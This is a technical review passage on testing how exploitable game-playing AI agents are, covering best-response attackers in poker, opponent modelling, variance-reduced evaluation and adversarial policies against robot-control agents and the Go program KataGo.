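An earlier version of *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) examined how its attacker beat AlphaZero at Go. The attacker avoided passing until the board was almost full. AlphaZero predicted a win until the very end, then passed, which ended the game. The attacker won under the computer's scoring rules, but human players would have removed its dead stones and awarded the game to AlphaZero. AlphaZero had probably met such positions only early in its self-play training and had since forgotten that passing there would lose.

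Whether this is a real weakness depends on the rules the agent will play under, a question that came up again with later attacks on the Go program KataGo. The bound is correct for the game as the computer scores it, but a developer still needs to look at the games themselves, because they couldn't tell from the win rate alone that the attack depends on a scoring convention.

Training an attacker was harder in chess. In the 2020 experiments, the attacker learned to exploit an agent trained for 50,000 steps, but not one trained for 100,000 or more. Against the longer-trained agents, an attacker starting from a random network never won, so it had no successes to learn from. Yet the chess agent was not especially strong, since even with its full search it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. An ordinary chess program might well have been a better attacker than the trained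 one. The 2020 paper suggests starting the attacker from a network that has already learned from the agent's games against itself.

ISMCTS-BR also takes a lot of computation. The final experiments each used about 132 of Google's specialised AI chips, and the attacker has to be retrained for every agent. In Leduc poker, computing an exact best response to a stored policy took 30 microseconds, while the 2020 version of the learned attacker took 150 seconds, five million times as long. Even for the larger games in the library that Rudolph and colleagues released, a tester can compute an exact best response in under two minutes, so there is no reason to train an attacker for them.

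### Attackers that look a few moves ahead

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý developed an attacker that doesn't have to train separately for each agent. Their method, continual depth-limited best response (CDBR), works much like DeepStack but holds the tested agent's policy fixed.

Each time the attacker has to act, the program builds a tree of the next few moves, using the agent's real policy for the agent's moves. At the edge of the tree, a value function estimates what each possible hand is worth to each player if both play an equilibrium from there on. Its inputs are the public situation and the probabilities of both players' hands. The program then runs CFR for the attacker and plays the resulting move.

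Like other programs that search for an equilibrium, DeepStack has to add to its search tree to allow for an opponent that played differently earlier in the hand. CDBR can leave out this addition because the tested agent can't change its earlier play. The value function doesn't depend on the agent, so a developer can train one network for a game and use it to test any number of agents.

Unlike LBR, CDBR is also guaranteed to earn at least the game value, as an equilibrium policy would, because it chooses the best policy in each tree. This guarantee assumes that the value function is exact and that CFR has converged, and errors in either weaken it. In Leduc poker, LBR could no longer win anything from a strategy produced by 34 iterations of CFR, and it did worse as the number of iterations rose. With an exact value function, CDBR's winnings never fell below zero.

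The table shows the share of the maximum gain that each attacker achieved against a random player. The ISMCTS-BR figures come from *Approximate Exploitability*.

| Game | CDBR, one action ahead | CDBR, three actions ahead | ISMCTS-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 74.4% | 96% | 98% |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 98.5% | 100% | 97% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 93.5% | 100% | 95% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 90.7% | 100% | 97% |

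Against the later version of Slumbot, CDBR won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/h with four betting options. Milec and colleagues report that this is significantly more than LBR's 1,388 or ISMCTS-BR's 1,259. All three figures are lower bounds, so CDBR's, the largest, is the one to quote for that version.

Searching deeper usually improves CDBR, but not always. A deeper search may find an early mistake by the agent and steer the game towards it, away from a part of the game where the agent would have made a much bigger one. CDBR misses the bigger mistake because it assumes perfect play beyond the edge of its search tree.

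Milec and colleagues illustrate this problem with a version of Battleships in which each player hides one ship on a 2 × 2 board. The agent always shoots at the top-left corner last, so an attacker that puts its ship there always wins. CDBR scored 1.00, the maximum, when it looked three of the agent's moves ahead, but only 0.25, the game value, when it looked one or two moves ahead. At those shorter depths, it rated the corner no higher than the other squares because it evaluated later play as if the agent would shoot sensibly.

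Adapting Beyond Depth-limit (ABD), a 2025 method, replaces the value function with a short list of complete strategies that the attacker could follow beyond the edge of the tree. The program estimates the value of each strategy by playing it out against the real agent. In the small Battleships game, four strategies were enough for the attacker to find the winning corner while looking only one move ahead.

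Since the agent's policy is now fixed throughout the game, one pass of backward induction replaces CFR. The search is also smaller, because ABD can start from the attacker's actual hand and consider only the agent's possible hands, while CDBR has to consider every hand either player might hold.

In Leduc poker, ABD's advantage over CDBR depended on where the agent made its mistakes. One agent bet or checked in the second round but folded to a bet when it could no longer raise. CDBR won 1 chip per hand from it and ABD won 4.2. Against 1,000 randomly generated agents, CDBR won 2.48 chips on average and ABD won 2.54. ABD also found the safe corner in a 5 × 5 version of Battleships with more than $10^{50}$ possible histories, using three strategies and 100 simulated games for each position at the edge.

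The Battleships agents had a weakness that was simple to exploit once the search could detect it. ABD may miss a weakness if none of the strategies on its list can exploit it, and a complete list is impractical because it would contain roughly $10^{25}$ strategies for a medium-sized Battleships game. The 2025 experiments did not include no-limit poker, so they don't show whether ABD would win more from a program like Slumbot than CDBR would.

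### What each method needs

All four methods use the agent's action probabilities, including those for hands it doesn't hold. They differ more in what knowledge of the game they require and when they do the computation.

| Method | Knowledge of the game | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| LBR | A poker rule for estimating values, and a good choice of bet sizes and rounds | Many queries to the agent during play, but no training |
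| ISMCTS-BR | The rules, and sometimes a curriculum | A large training run for each agent |
| CDBR | A value function for the game | Training once per game, then CFR at each decision |
| ABD | A list of useful strategies | Simulated games against the agent at each decision |

Each method also needs the number of possible hidden hands to be manageable. In hold'em, the attacker sees two cards, which leaves 1,225 possible hands for the agent. In gin rummy, the agent's ten cards could be any of more than a billion combinations, too many to update the probability of each after every move. *Approximate Exploitability* suggests that sampling might relax this requirement for ISMCTS-BR, but does not test it.

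For poker, LBR is the natural place to start because it needs no training, and on the later version of Slumbot it found more than three quarters of the exploitability that CDBR found. For a new game with no good heuristic, ISMCTS-BR needs the least preparation by experts, but a tester comparing many agents would have to train it again for each one. CDBR can reuse its initial training for all the agents, though that training can require a lot of computation. Moravčík and colleagues used more than 175 processor-years to generate the training examples for just one of DeepStack's value networks.

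The agent's speed can determine which method to use. For each bet it evaluates, LBR needs the agent's response with every possible hand. If the agent calculates its policy for all hands at once, as DeepStack does, testing 56 bet sizes takes about 57 times as long as ordinary play. If it must calculate the policy for each hand separately, the test can take up to 74,000 times as long. At that rate, an agent that normally plays a hand in one second would need most of a day per test hand, and Lisý and Bowling averaged each of their results over 100,000 hands.

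## What can be tested when the agent's policy is hidden?

The four attackers in the previous section all use the agent's action probabilities. A tester who can only play against the agent or read logs of its games has to estimate those probabilities, build an attack from them and play it against the real agent. Even if the estimated probabilities are wrong, the agent's measured loss still estimates a lower bound on its worst-case loss. But inaccurate probabilities usually produce a weak attack, so the tester needs accurate ones from a limited number of games.

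### Counting the agent's actions

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, attacked limit hold'em programs with a method called frequentist best response. The method uses a log of the agent's hands, including its private cards, to build a model of the agent. It matches each logged action to an information set in an abstraction of the game, and the model chooses actions at each information set as often as the agent did in the log. If the agent never acted at an information set, the model always calls there. The attack is a best response to this model, computed over the abstraction's 6.45 billion states.

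The strength of the attack depends heavily on which opponent the agent faced in the logged games. Johanson and colleagues had the best results with a trivial player that calls or raises with equal probability, because it takes the agent into many different betting sequences. Logs of the agent playing itself, or playing a near-equilibrium program, had to be much longer. They typically used 5 million hands, though 1 million still gave reasonable attacks.

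They built attacks on seven programs. The attack on A60, a failed experiment with serious weaknesses, won 2,170 mbb/h, while a near-equilibrium player won only 93 against the same program. The attack on PsOpti4 won 137 mbb/h, compared with a previous best of 75. PsOpti4 plays too slowly for an exact test, so a bound from play is especially useful.

These attacks worked badly against programs other than their targets. The attack on A60 lost to all seven of its other opponents, by between 305 and 701 mbb/h. The attacks on the other six programs all lost to A60, despite its weaknesses. Even a small difference between programs reduced an attack's winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm and abstraction, and differed only in the number of iterations. The attack on S1399 won 75 mbb/h from S1239, about 70% of the 106 won by the attack designed for S1239. A tester's model always differs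 somewhat from the real agent, so an attack that relies completely on the model can lose much of its effectiveness.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues reduced this problem with a restricted Nash response, the hedged attack introduced earlier. Before each hand, a hidden coin toss decides whether the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand, which happens with probability $p$, or can play freely. The attacker's equilibrium policy in this modified game is an ordinary equilibrium policy when $p$ is 0 and a best response to the model when $p$ is 1.

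This is the main use of CFR for a tester. CFR updates the attacker's policy as usual, but updates only the free part of the opponent's policy. Each solution took less than a day on one processor.

Johanson and colleagues proved that no equally safe attack wins more from the model. Let $\hat\sigma$ be the model, $\tau$ the restricted Nash response, $\varepsilon$ the exploitability of $\tau$, and $v$ the attacker's game value. When the opponent plays freely, it does as much damage to $\tau$ as possible, so $\tau$ earns

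$$p\,u(\tau, \hat\sigma) + (1-p)(v - \varepsilon)$$

Now take any other attack $\tau'$ whose exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$. Against the same opponent, it earns at least

$$p\,u(\tau', \hat\sigma) + (1-p)(v - \varepsilon)$$

But $\tau$ is a best response to this opponent, so $\tau'$ can't earn more than $\tau$. Cancelling the shared terms gives $u(\tau, \hat\sigma) \ge u(\tau', \hat\sigma)$.

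The Kuhn poker agent from the earlier sections shows how $p$ affects the attack. It folds every queen to a bet, while an equilibrium policy calls with one queen in three. Suppose the model is exactly right. If $p$ is below 2/3, the opponent's free play can include enough calls with a queen to raise the overall calling rate to one third, so the attacker plays an equilibrium policy and gains nothing. If $p$ is above 2/3, the free play can't raise the rate that far. The attacker then bets every jack and no kings, and wins the maximum of 1/9 of a chip per hand.

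The attacker also calls with a queen one third of the time when it has checked and the agent bets. Calling and folding a queen earn the same against this agent, so a best response could do either. But an attack that always calls, or always folds, has an exploitability of 4/9 of a chip. Mixing the two lowers this to 1/3 of a chip without reducing what the attacker earns against the agent.

In Kuhn poker the attack changes all at once because the agent has only one flaw. In larger games the agent has many flaws, which become worth attacking at different values of $p$, so the trade-off is smoother. In hold'em, Johanson and colleagues plotted how much each attack won from the model against how exploitable the attack itself was. The curves rose steeply and then flattened, so giving up a small part of the winnings removed most of the exploitability.

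Li and Huang plotted similar curves for Leduc poker and found that the best value of $p$ varied widely between opponents. The most exploitable attack was the full best response to the mildest opponent. Against a near-equilibrium opponent, many of the attacker's actions are almost tied, but a best response always commits fully to one of them.

For the hold'em matches, Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ so that each attack had an exploitability of about 100 mbb/h. The table shows winnings in mbb/h. The averages cover the seven target programs and the near-equilibrium player.

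| Target | Near-equilibrium player against target | Best response against target | Restricted response against target | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
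| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

Compared with the best responses, the hedged attacks won much less from A60 and A80, but about as much from the three S programs. Against S1239, the hedged attack won slightly more than the best response, which can happen because both were built from an imperfect model. The hedged attack on S1399 also won 105 mbb/h from S1239, 6 less than the attack designed for S1239.

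A tester looking for the worst case should therefore try several values of $p$, including 1, and see which attack wins most from the real agent.

Hedged attacks also help when there is no time to model a new agent. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four ready-made attacks and let it switch between them according to their results during a 1,000-hand match. Against two competition programs that had not been used to build the attacks, the program with hedged attacks won more than the near-equilibrium player did, while the program with pure best responses did poorly. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2014) uses Monte Carlo CFR to compute restricted responses for larger games.

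### Using the model only where there is data

Using a single value of $p$ assumes that the whole model is equally reliable, but a log contains many examples of the agent's opening decisions and few or none of some later ones. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) showed how this can affect an attack on a version of Orange, an overly aggressive program that could lose at most 28 mbb/h to any attack within the paper's abstraction.

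With a log of a million hands, raising $p$ increased the attack's winnings against the model, but at high values the attack did much worse against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising $p$ could make the attack worse than an equilibrium policy. A million hands of Orange playing itself were also no use, because the attack led to situations that never came up in self-play, and in those situations the model simply called.

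Their solution, data-biased response, sets a separate probability for each information set. One version uses

$$p(I) = p_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{s + n_I}$$

where $n_I$ is the number of times the log shows the agent acting at $I$, and $s$ is a constant. If $s$ is 1, a single observation gives half the maximum weight, and nine observations give 90% of it. If there are no observations, the opponent plays freely at that point, so the attacker prepares for the worst. Another version raises the weight in equal steps over the first ten observations.

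Both versions avoided the drop in winnings at high values of $p$. The ten-step version was also safe with small logs, although 100 or 1,000 hands improved its winnings very little. It could learn something from self-play too. A version that gave the model full weight after one observation still did badly. The default of calling therefore caused only part of the problem, and noise in the observed frequencies caused the rest.

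These methods need logs that show the agent's private cards. Without them, the tester can count only how often the agent takes each action after a given sequence of public events. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) estimates the agent's policy by choosing one that is close to equilibrium and matches the observed frequencies. For example, if an equilibrium policy raises with 50% of hands and the agent raises with 30%, the paper's main method assumes that the agent raises with its best 30%.

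If an attacker bets every hand in Kuhn poker, the tested agent calls a third of the time, while an equilibrium policy calls 4/9 of the time. Assuming that the missing calls are the weakest ones leads to the correct conclusion that the agent folds its queens. But an agent that called with two thirds of its kings and one third of its queens would have the same overall rate. The attacker can tell the two agents apart by looking at the hands where it holds a king, because the tested agent never calls then and the other calls one time in six. In hold'em, the attacker's two cards rule out a far smaller share of the agent's hands, so such comparisons reveal less.

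Ganzfried and Sandholm's program played a near-equilibrium policy for 1,000 hands and then recomputed its attack every 50 hands. Against three weak competition programs, it won between 807 and 1,156 mbb/h, while the near-equilibrium policy won between 552 and 665. But its win rate against a player that always raises fell for several hundred hands after the switch. In hand 1,006, the program raised on the last round with a very weak hand because its model predicted that the opponent would fold weak hands, as an equilibrium player would. The program had rarely raised in that situation during the first 1,000 hands, so it had seen too few responses to correct the model.

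### An attacker that learns from past hands

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network to attack an opponent without building an explicit model of it. One part of the network processes the current hand, and another part, a transformer, processes the actions and revealed cards from earlier hands against the same opponent. They trained the network by reinforcement learning against strong versions of itself, a wider selection of its past versions, and hand-written players with obvious flaws.

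The table shows its winnings in big blinds per hand against the flawed players. To measure the effect of memory, Murgoci and colleagues also ran the same network with the earlier hands hidden.

| Game | Opponents | With earlier hands | Without earlier hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Seen in training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc poker | New | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn poker | Seen in training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
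| Kuhn poker | New | 0.10 | 0.03 |

About half of the winnings in Leduc therefore came from adapting to the opponent, and this worked just as well on new opponents. A tester could train such a network once and then use it on many agents just by playing against them. However, most of the new Leduc opponents were variations on the styles used in training, such as raising or folding too often, so the results don't show whether the network would find an unusual flaw in a strong agent. Murgoci and colleagues also tested it only in two small games, where a tester could estimate the agent's whole policy instead.

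### A query budget

How many samples would that take? Suppose the tester can present the agent with the same situation repeatedly and see one action each time. To estimate a probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the tester needs up to

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

samples. This is the worst case, when the true probability is one half. The totals below assume two actions at each information set and include both seats. For the largest game, the table uses a simplified no-limit hold'em that Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, describe as very small.

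| Game | Information sets | Samples | Time at one sample per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 4,620 | 77 minutes |
| Leduc poker | 288 | 110,880 | 31 hours |
| Simplified no-limit hold'em | 8 million | 3.08 billion | 98 years |

If the agent reports its probabilities directly, the tester needs only one query per information set. For the simplified no-limit game, that would take 93 days at the same speed.

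Even with 385 samples per information set, up to one estimate in twenty will be off by more than 0.05, which could mean about 14 of the 288 estimates in Leduc. To be 95% confident that all 288 are within 0.05, the tester would need about 1,400 samples per information set. Small errors don't always matter, though. If the Kuhn agent called with 30% of its queens and the tester estimated 35%, the tester would choose the wrong attack, but the right one would win only about 0.02 of a chip more per hand because the two are nearly tied at that calling rate.

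A tester who can only play against the agent can't choose which situations come up, so testing rare ones takes many hands. If an information set comes up once in 1,000 hands, 385 observations take about 385,000 hands. Li and Huang had this problem in a larger version of Leduc poker. Three of their opponents played perfectly except for isolated blunders, which a best response could exploit for at least 1.3 chips per hand. After 800 hands, their program had won nothing extra from any of them, because the situation with the blunder hadn't come up often enough to confirm it.

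Grouping similar information sets reduces the number of samples needed. Li and Huang combined Leduc's 288 information sets into 12 groups. They still estimate that it takes around 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent's frequency of taking some action has shifted from 10% to 28%, because their test accounts for repeated checks on many frequencies at once. Grouping can also hide a flaw if the agent makes opposite mistakes within one group. It may be more efficient to start with a rough model, find the attack that looks best, and use most of the remaining samples on the situations that attack leads to.

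### Confirming the loss in fresh play

The loss that a model predicts is usually too high. Suppose each attack's predicted winnings $\hat u(\tau)$ are correct on average. Choosing the attack with the highest prediction favours those that the errors happen to flatter, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\tau \hat u(\tau)\right] \ge \max_\tau u(\tau)$$

The right-hand side is the true best-response value, which is the most any attack can win against the agent. The average prediction is therefore at least as high as this worst case, and the chosen attack's real winnings can't exceed it.

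An agent that plays rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random cannot be exploited, but its observed frequencies after 100 throws will be slightly uneven. A tester who computed a best response to those frequencies would, on average, predict a gain of about 0.085 per throw, although the true expected gain is zero for any strategy. The winnings estimated from Johanson and Bowling's model of Orange were too high in the same way.

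The tester therefore has to measure the chosen attack against the real agent in new games, separate from any used to choose between attacks.

Measuring how much an attacker wins from a hidden agent can take many games because luck strongly affects each result. In 2015, professional players beat the no-limit poker program Claudico by about 90 mbb/h (thousandths of a big blind per hand) over 80,000 hands, and the result was only borderline statistically significant. Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT to remove much of the luck from such results. It works when the agent's policy is hidden because it requires only one side's policy, and the tester always knows the attacker's.

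AIVAT adds a correction to the result of each hand. In simplified form, the corrected result is

$$Y = X + \sum_h \left[\sum_a p_h(a)\,v(h,a) - v(h,a_h)\right]$$

Here $X$ is the attacker's actual winnings, and $h$ runs over the deals and the attacker's own choices during the hand. The probability of each possible outcome or action $a$ is $p_h(a)$, the one that occurred is $a_h$, and $v$ estimates what each is worth to the attacker. Each term subtracts the value of what happened from the average value of what could have happened. These terms average to zero as long as $v$ doesn't depend on the hand it corrects, so a poor estimate removes less of the luck but doesn't bias the result.

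In the Kuhn example, the best attack earns an average of 1/9 of a chip overall, with averages of −1/2 with a jack, −1/3 with a queen and 7/6 with a king. The correction is $\frac{1}{9} - \frac{7}{6} = -\frac{19}{18}$ when the attacker is dealt a king, $+\frac{11}{18}$ for a jack and $+\frac{8}{18}$ for a queen, and the three sum to zero. If the attacker folds its queens to a bet, this adjustment alone removes about a third of the variance.

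The full method also averages over the other private cards the attacker could have held. The agent can't see those cards, so it would have acted the same way whichever ones the attacker held. The tester can calculate how likely the attacker would have been to make the same choices with each hand.

In no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds per hand to 4. Measuring a win rate to within 100 mbb/h would take about 6,300 hands instead of 65,000. The benefit depends on how well $v$ matches the players. In Leduc poker, when the known player used an equilibrium strategy, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8% against an opponent playing the same equilibrium, but by 75% against one that called and raised at random.

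Testers can also play fewer games by stopping once the result is clear. But they will get many false results if they check an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand and stop when it first excludes zero. Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated this in *AV-AIVAT* with players whose true win rate was zero. In 61% of runs, the interval excluded zero at some point in the first 5,000 hands.

AV-AIVAT combines variance-reducing corrections with confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to remain valid however often the tester checks them. On 71,439 hands of no-limit hold'em from 15 setups of language-model agents, the corrections reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Measuring a win rate to within 1 big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands without the corrections as with them.

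That figure comes from an approximate type of confidence sequence, which is guaranteed only in the limit of many hands. In the simulation with no true effect, it gave a false result in 10.4% of runs instead of the intended 5%. An exact type is much slower, because it has to allow for the largest possible result of a single hand. If that result is $B$, the margin of error after $t$ hands is at least

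$$\frac{4B\log(2/\alpha)}{t}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. With $B$ at 200 big blinds and $\alpha$ at 5%, a margin of 1 big blind takes at least 2,951 hands, no matter how much AIVAT reduces the variance. With this type, uncorrected results needed only 1.37 times as many hands as corrected ones. Even that comparison isn't fully rigorous, because Li and colleagues could not prove that corrected results stay within 200 big blinds.

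A margin of 1 big blind, or 1,000 mbb/h, is small enough to confirm losses like the 3,000 mbb/h or more that local best response found in competition programs, but too large to confirm most of the losses in the table of hold'em attacks. The tester must also avoid adjusting $v$ to suit the results. AV-AIVAT improves $v$ during the match, but only by learning from earlier hands. According to Li and colleagues, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) warns that tuning $v$ after the match can make chance results look significant.

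### Agents that remember, adapt or change

All these estimates assume the agent follows the same policy in every hand. If it remembers earlier hands, it can act differently with the same cards and bets, and counting its actions then gives an average that may not describe its policy at any point.

Suppose a version of the Kuhn agent calls a bet with every queen for 50 hands, folds every queen for the next 50, and keeps alternating. The counts would show that it calls with a queen half the time. The best attack on that average would win 1/36 of a chip per hand more than the game value. An attacker that knew the schedule could switch between two attacks and win 5/36 more than the game value, so the average understates the loss by four fifths. One of AlphaExploitem's test opponents in Kuhn poker similarly changes style every 50 hands.

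If the tester can reset the agent's memory before each hand, the ordinary methods work, but they test only how the agent behaves with an empty memory. Otherwise a whole match counts as one game, which is far too large to estimate by counting. The tester can still run a fixed attack over many complete matches, restarting the agent before each one, and use the match totals as the data. Hands within a match are not independent, and AV-AIVAT's intervals, which are valid only if the average result is constant, don't apply to them. The same problem arises with language-model agents that carry text from one game to the next.

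An adaptive agent may also learn from the millions of hands that a tester plays to model it, and play differently by the time the attack begins. It might even play badly at first and then exploit the attacker's response, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem. They also point out that being ahead doesn't make it safe for an attacker to take risks, because the lead may come from luck against an equilibrium player.

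Li and Huang simulated this kind of trap in Leduc poker. Their opponent first played with obvious flaws, then switched to a best response once the attacker tried to exploit them. An attacker with no limit on its own exploitability lost 1.25 chips per hand over the match, while one with a strict limit lost 0.009. The limit protects the attacker but doesn't by itself help the tester measure how exploitable the agent is.

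If the developer updates the agent during a test, the log mixes two policies, so the tester should record the version used in each game. A measured loss applies only to the version tested. Old attacks are still worth running on a new version, since it may keep some of the same weaknesses. The results for S1239 and S1399 suggest that hedged attacks are better for this than best responses, since they kept about 95% of their winnings between the two programs, while best responses kept between 71% and 77%.

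## Does a solver find weaknesses that an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker misses?

CFR and the exact best-response calculation both need a finite game that a program can search. A tester can avoid this requirement by treating the frozen agent as part of the environment and training an attacker with standard reinforcement learning. The usual choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The attacker plays many games, and after each batch PPO makes the actions that led to better-than-expected results a little more likely. PPO needs only a simulator and the result of each game.

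Researchers now commonly use reinforcement-learning attackers when a game is too large for an exact test. *NashPG* (2025), for example, reports exact exploitability for games such as Leduc poker and abrupt dark hex, and trains a new PPO attacker against each agent in larger games. *FootsiesGym* (2026) does the same for agents that play a fighting game.

### Attacks on simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that control simulated robots. In one game, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. Other researchers had trained the agents by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker had play-only access to the agent and received a reward only at the end of each game.

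The blocker from the original self-play training beat the runner in 47% of games. The attacker won 86% of games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the attacker but did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78%. The attack therefore works through what the runner sees. An odd posture alone isn't enough to beat the runner, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

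The method was less successful at sumo, where a player that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three humanoid agents fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attackers trained against the other two won only 62% and 45%, less than the best existing opponents did. Attacks on four-legged robots worked poorly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an agent is harder to confuse when the attacker controls fewer of the numbers the agent observes. The four-legged agents may still have weaknesses that these attacks missed, and an exact test could not check for them, because the robots move continuously and the game therefore has no finite tree.

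### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a much stronger agent. It was the best publicly available Go program, and with a normal amount of search it plays far better than any human. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. Like ISMCTS-BR in its Go tests, it searched ahead before each move and used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

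Wang and colleagues trained the attacker against early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more. The attacker's network also learned to predict details such as which player would own each point on the board, so it could learn even from games it lost.

The first attacker used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules, much like the earlier attack on AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The second attacker also beat the original KataGo, which could still pass early.

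| Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, winning 97.3% of games gives an average score of 0.946, close to the maximum. More search helped KataGo, but searching 10 million positions per move takes over an hour on a good home computer, and the attacker searched only 600 positions per move.

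The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then capturing the whole group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Amateur players can beat the attacker, so it didn't win by becoming better at Go. Wang and colleagues looked for an attacker that beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo can beat, because a generally stronger player would beat KataGo without revealing any particular weakness.

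Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, and these opponents often replied differently. The idea behind the attack transferred much better than the trained attacker did. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other people have since used the same idea against several programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt.

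These results show that a very strong agent can have a serious weakness. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this one before, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo heavily since its release in 2019. But the results don't show that CFR finds such weaknesses, because Wang and colleagues used tree search and reinforcement learning. CFR was designed for games with hidden information, and Go has none.

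### CFR and policy gradients as training methods

The largest experiment to compare CFR-based methods with ordinary reinforcement learning used them to train agents, not to attack them. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms in the five games for which they had written exact tests. Three of the algorithms, PPO and its relatives PPG and MMD, were plain policy-gradient methods. The other four were designed for games with hidden information. NFSP is based on fictitious play, PSRO on double oracle and ESCHER on CFR, while R-NaD is a more specialised policy-gradient method.

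They tried 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each game, with three runs per combination, then ran the best five combinations ten more times each with new random seeds. In these 7,000 runs, each of 10 million steps, none of the four specialised methods outperformed the plain ones. PSRO did especially badly in the four board games. At least half of its settings there ended with an exploitability of 0.98 or more, where 1 means that a worst-case opponent wins every game.

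Earlier studies may have favoured specialised methods partly because of how they set the entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices random. Policy-gradient methods did best on average when the bonus's weight was between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in widely used software range from 0 to 0.01. Researchers who kept the defaults may have been comparing their new methods with badly tuned policy-gradient methods.

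Rudolph and colleagues warn against treating their hypothesis as established. Four of the five games use a 3 × 3 board and involve no chance. ESCHER was the only CFR-based method they tested, so their results don't cover the neural version of CFR that Xu and colleagues later developed.

The study also doesn't show that policy gradients beat CFR when CFR can store the whole game in a table. Rudolph and colleagues ran table-based solvers on the same board games. The following table shows exploitability after 512 iterations.

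| Game | CFR | CFR+ | Discounted CFR | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark hex, 3 × 3 | 0.030 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.19 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.011 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.10 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.016 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.29 |

In comparison, agents trained with MMD had an approximate exploitability of about 0.20 in abrupt dark hex and 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe. The neural version of CFR lost to policy gradients, but the table-based version came much closer to equilibrium than either.

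The ranking can differ in other games. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) tested several methods on a takeover-auction model with about 6,655 states. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, lower than exact CFR reached within the budget used. PPO reached 0.031 but varied widely between runs, and a simpler policy-gradient method stopped improving at about 0.37.

PPO's good results in self-play don't show that it would find every weakness in a frozen agent, and ESCHER's poor results don't show that a CFR attacker would miss weaknesses. To train an agent with low exploitability, a method has to balance the probabilities of the agent's actions while its opponent keeps changing, whereas an attacker faces a fixed opponent and never needs to randomise. The best settings may differ too. Gleave and colleagues set the entropy bonus to zero for their attackers, while the agents that Rudolph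 and colleagues trained needed a large one.

### The nearest direct comparison

A fair comparison would run a CFR attacker and an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker against the same frozen agent, with the same access and computing time. Nobody appears to have published one. The closest is an experiment in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021). In the board game Diplomacy, players secretly write orders for all their units and then reveal them at the same time. The experiment used a popular two-player version, France against Austria, rather than the full seven-player game.

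The agent DORA averaged a score of 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after correcting for luck. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two kinds of attacker against it. One used actor-critic reinforcement learning, a policy-gradient method that also learns to estimate how good each position is. This attacker treated DORA as a black box and won 77.0% of games.

The other attacker used regret matching, the rule that CFR applies at each information set. On each turn, the program computed DORA's policy and listed promising orders for the attacker. It then ran regret matching for the attacker alone, holding DORA's policy fixed and using a value network to estimate the value of the resulting positions. The program used the results to train the attacker's networks for later games. This attacker won 90.5%, or 85.8% when DORA did an extra search for good orders during play. A version that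 trained only the value network won 65.7% without DORA's extra search and 60.5% with it.

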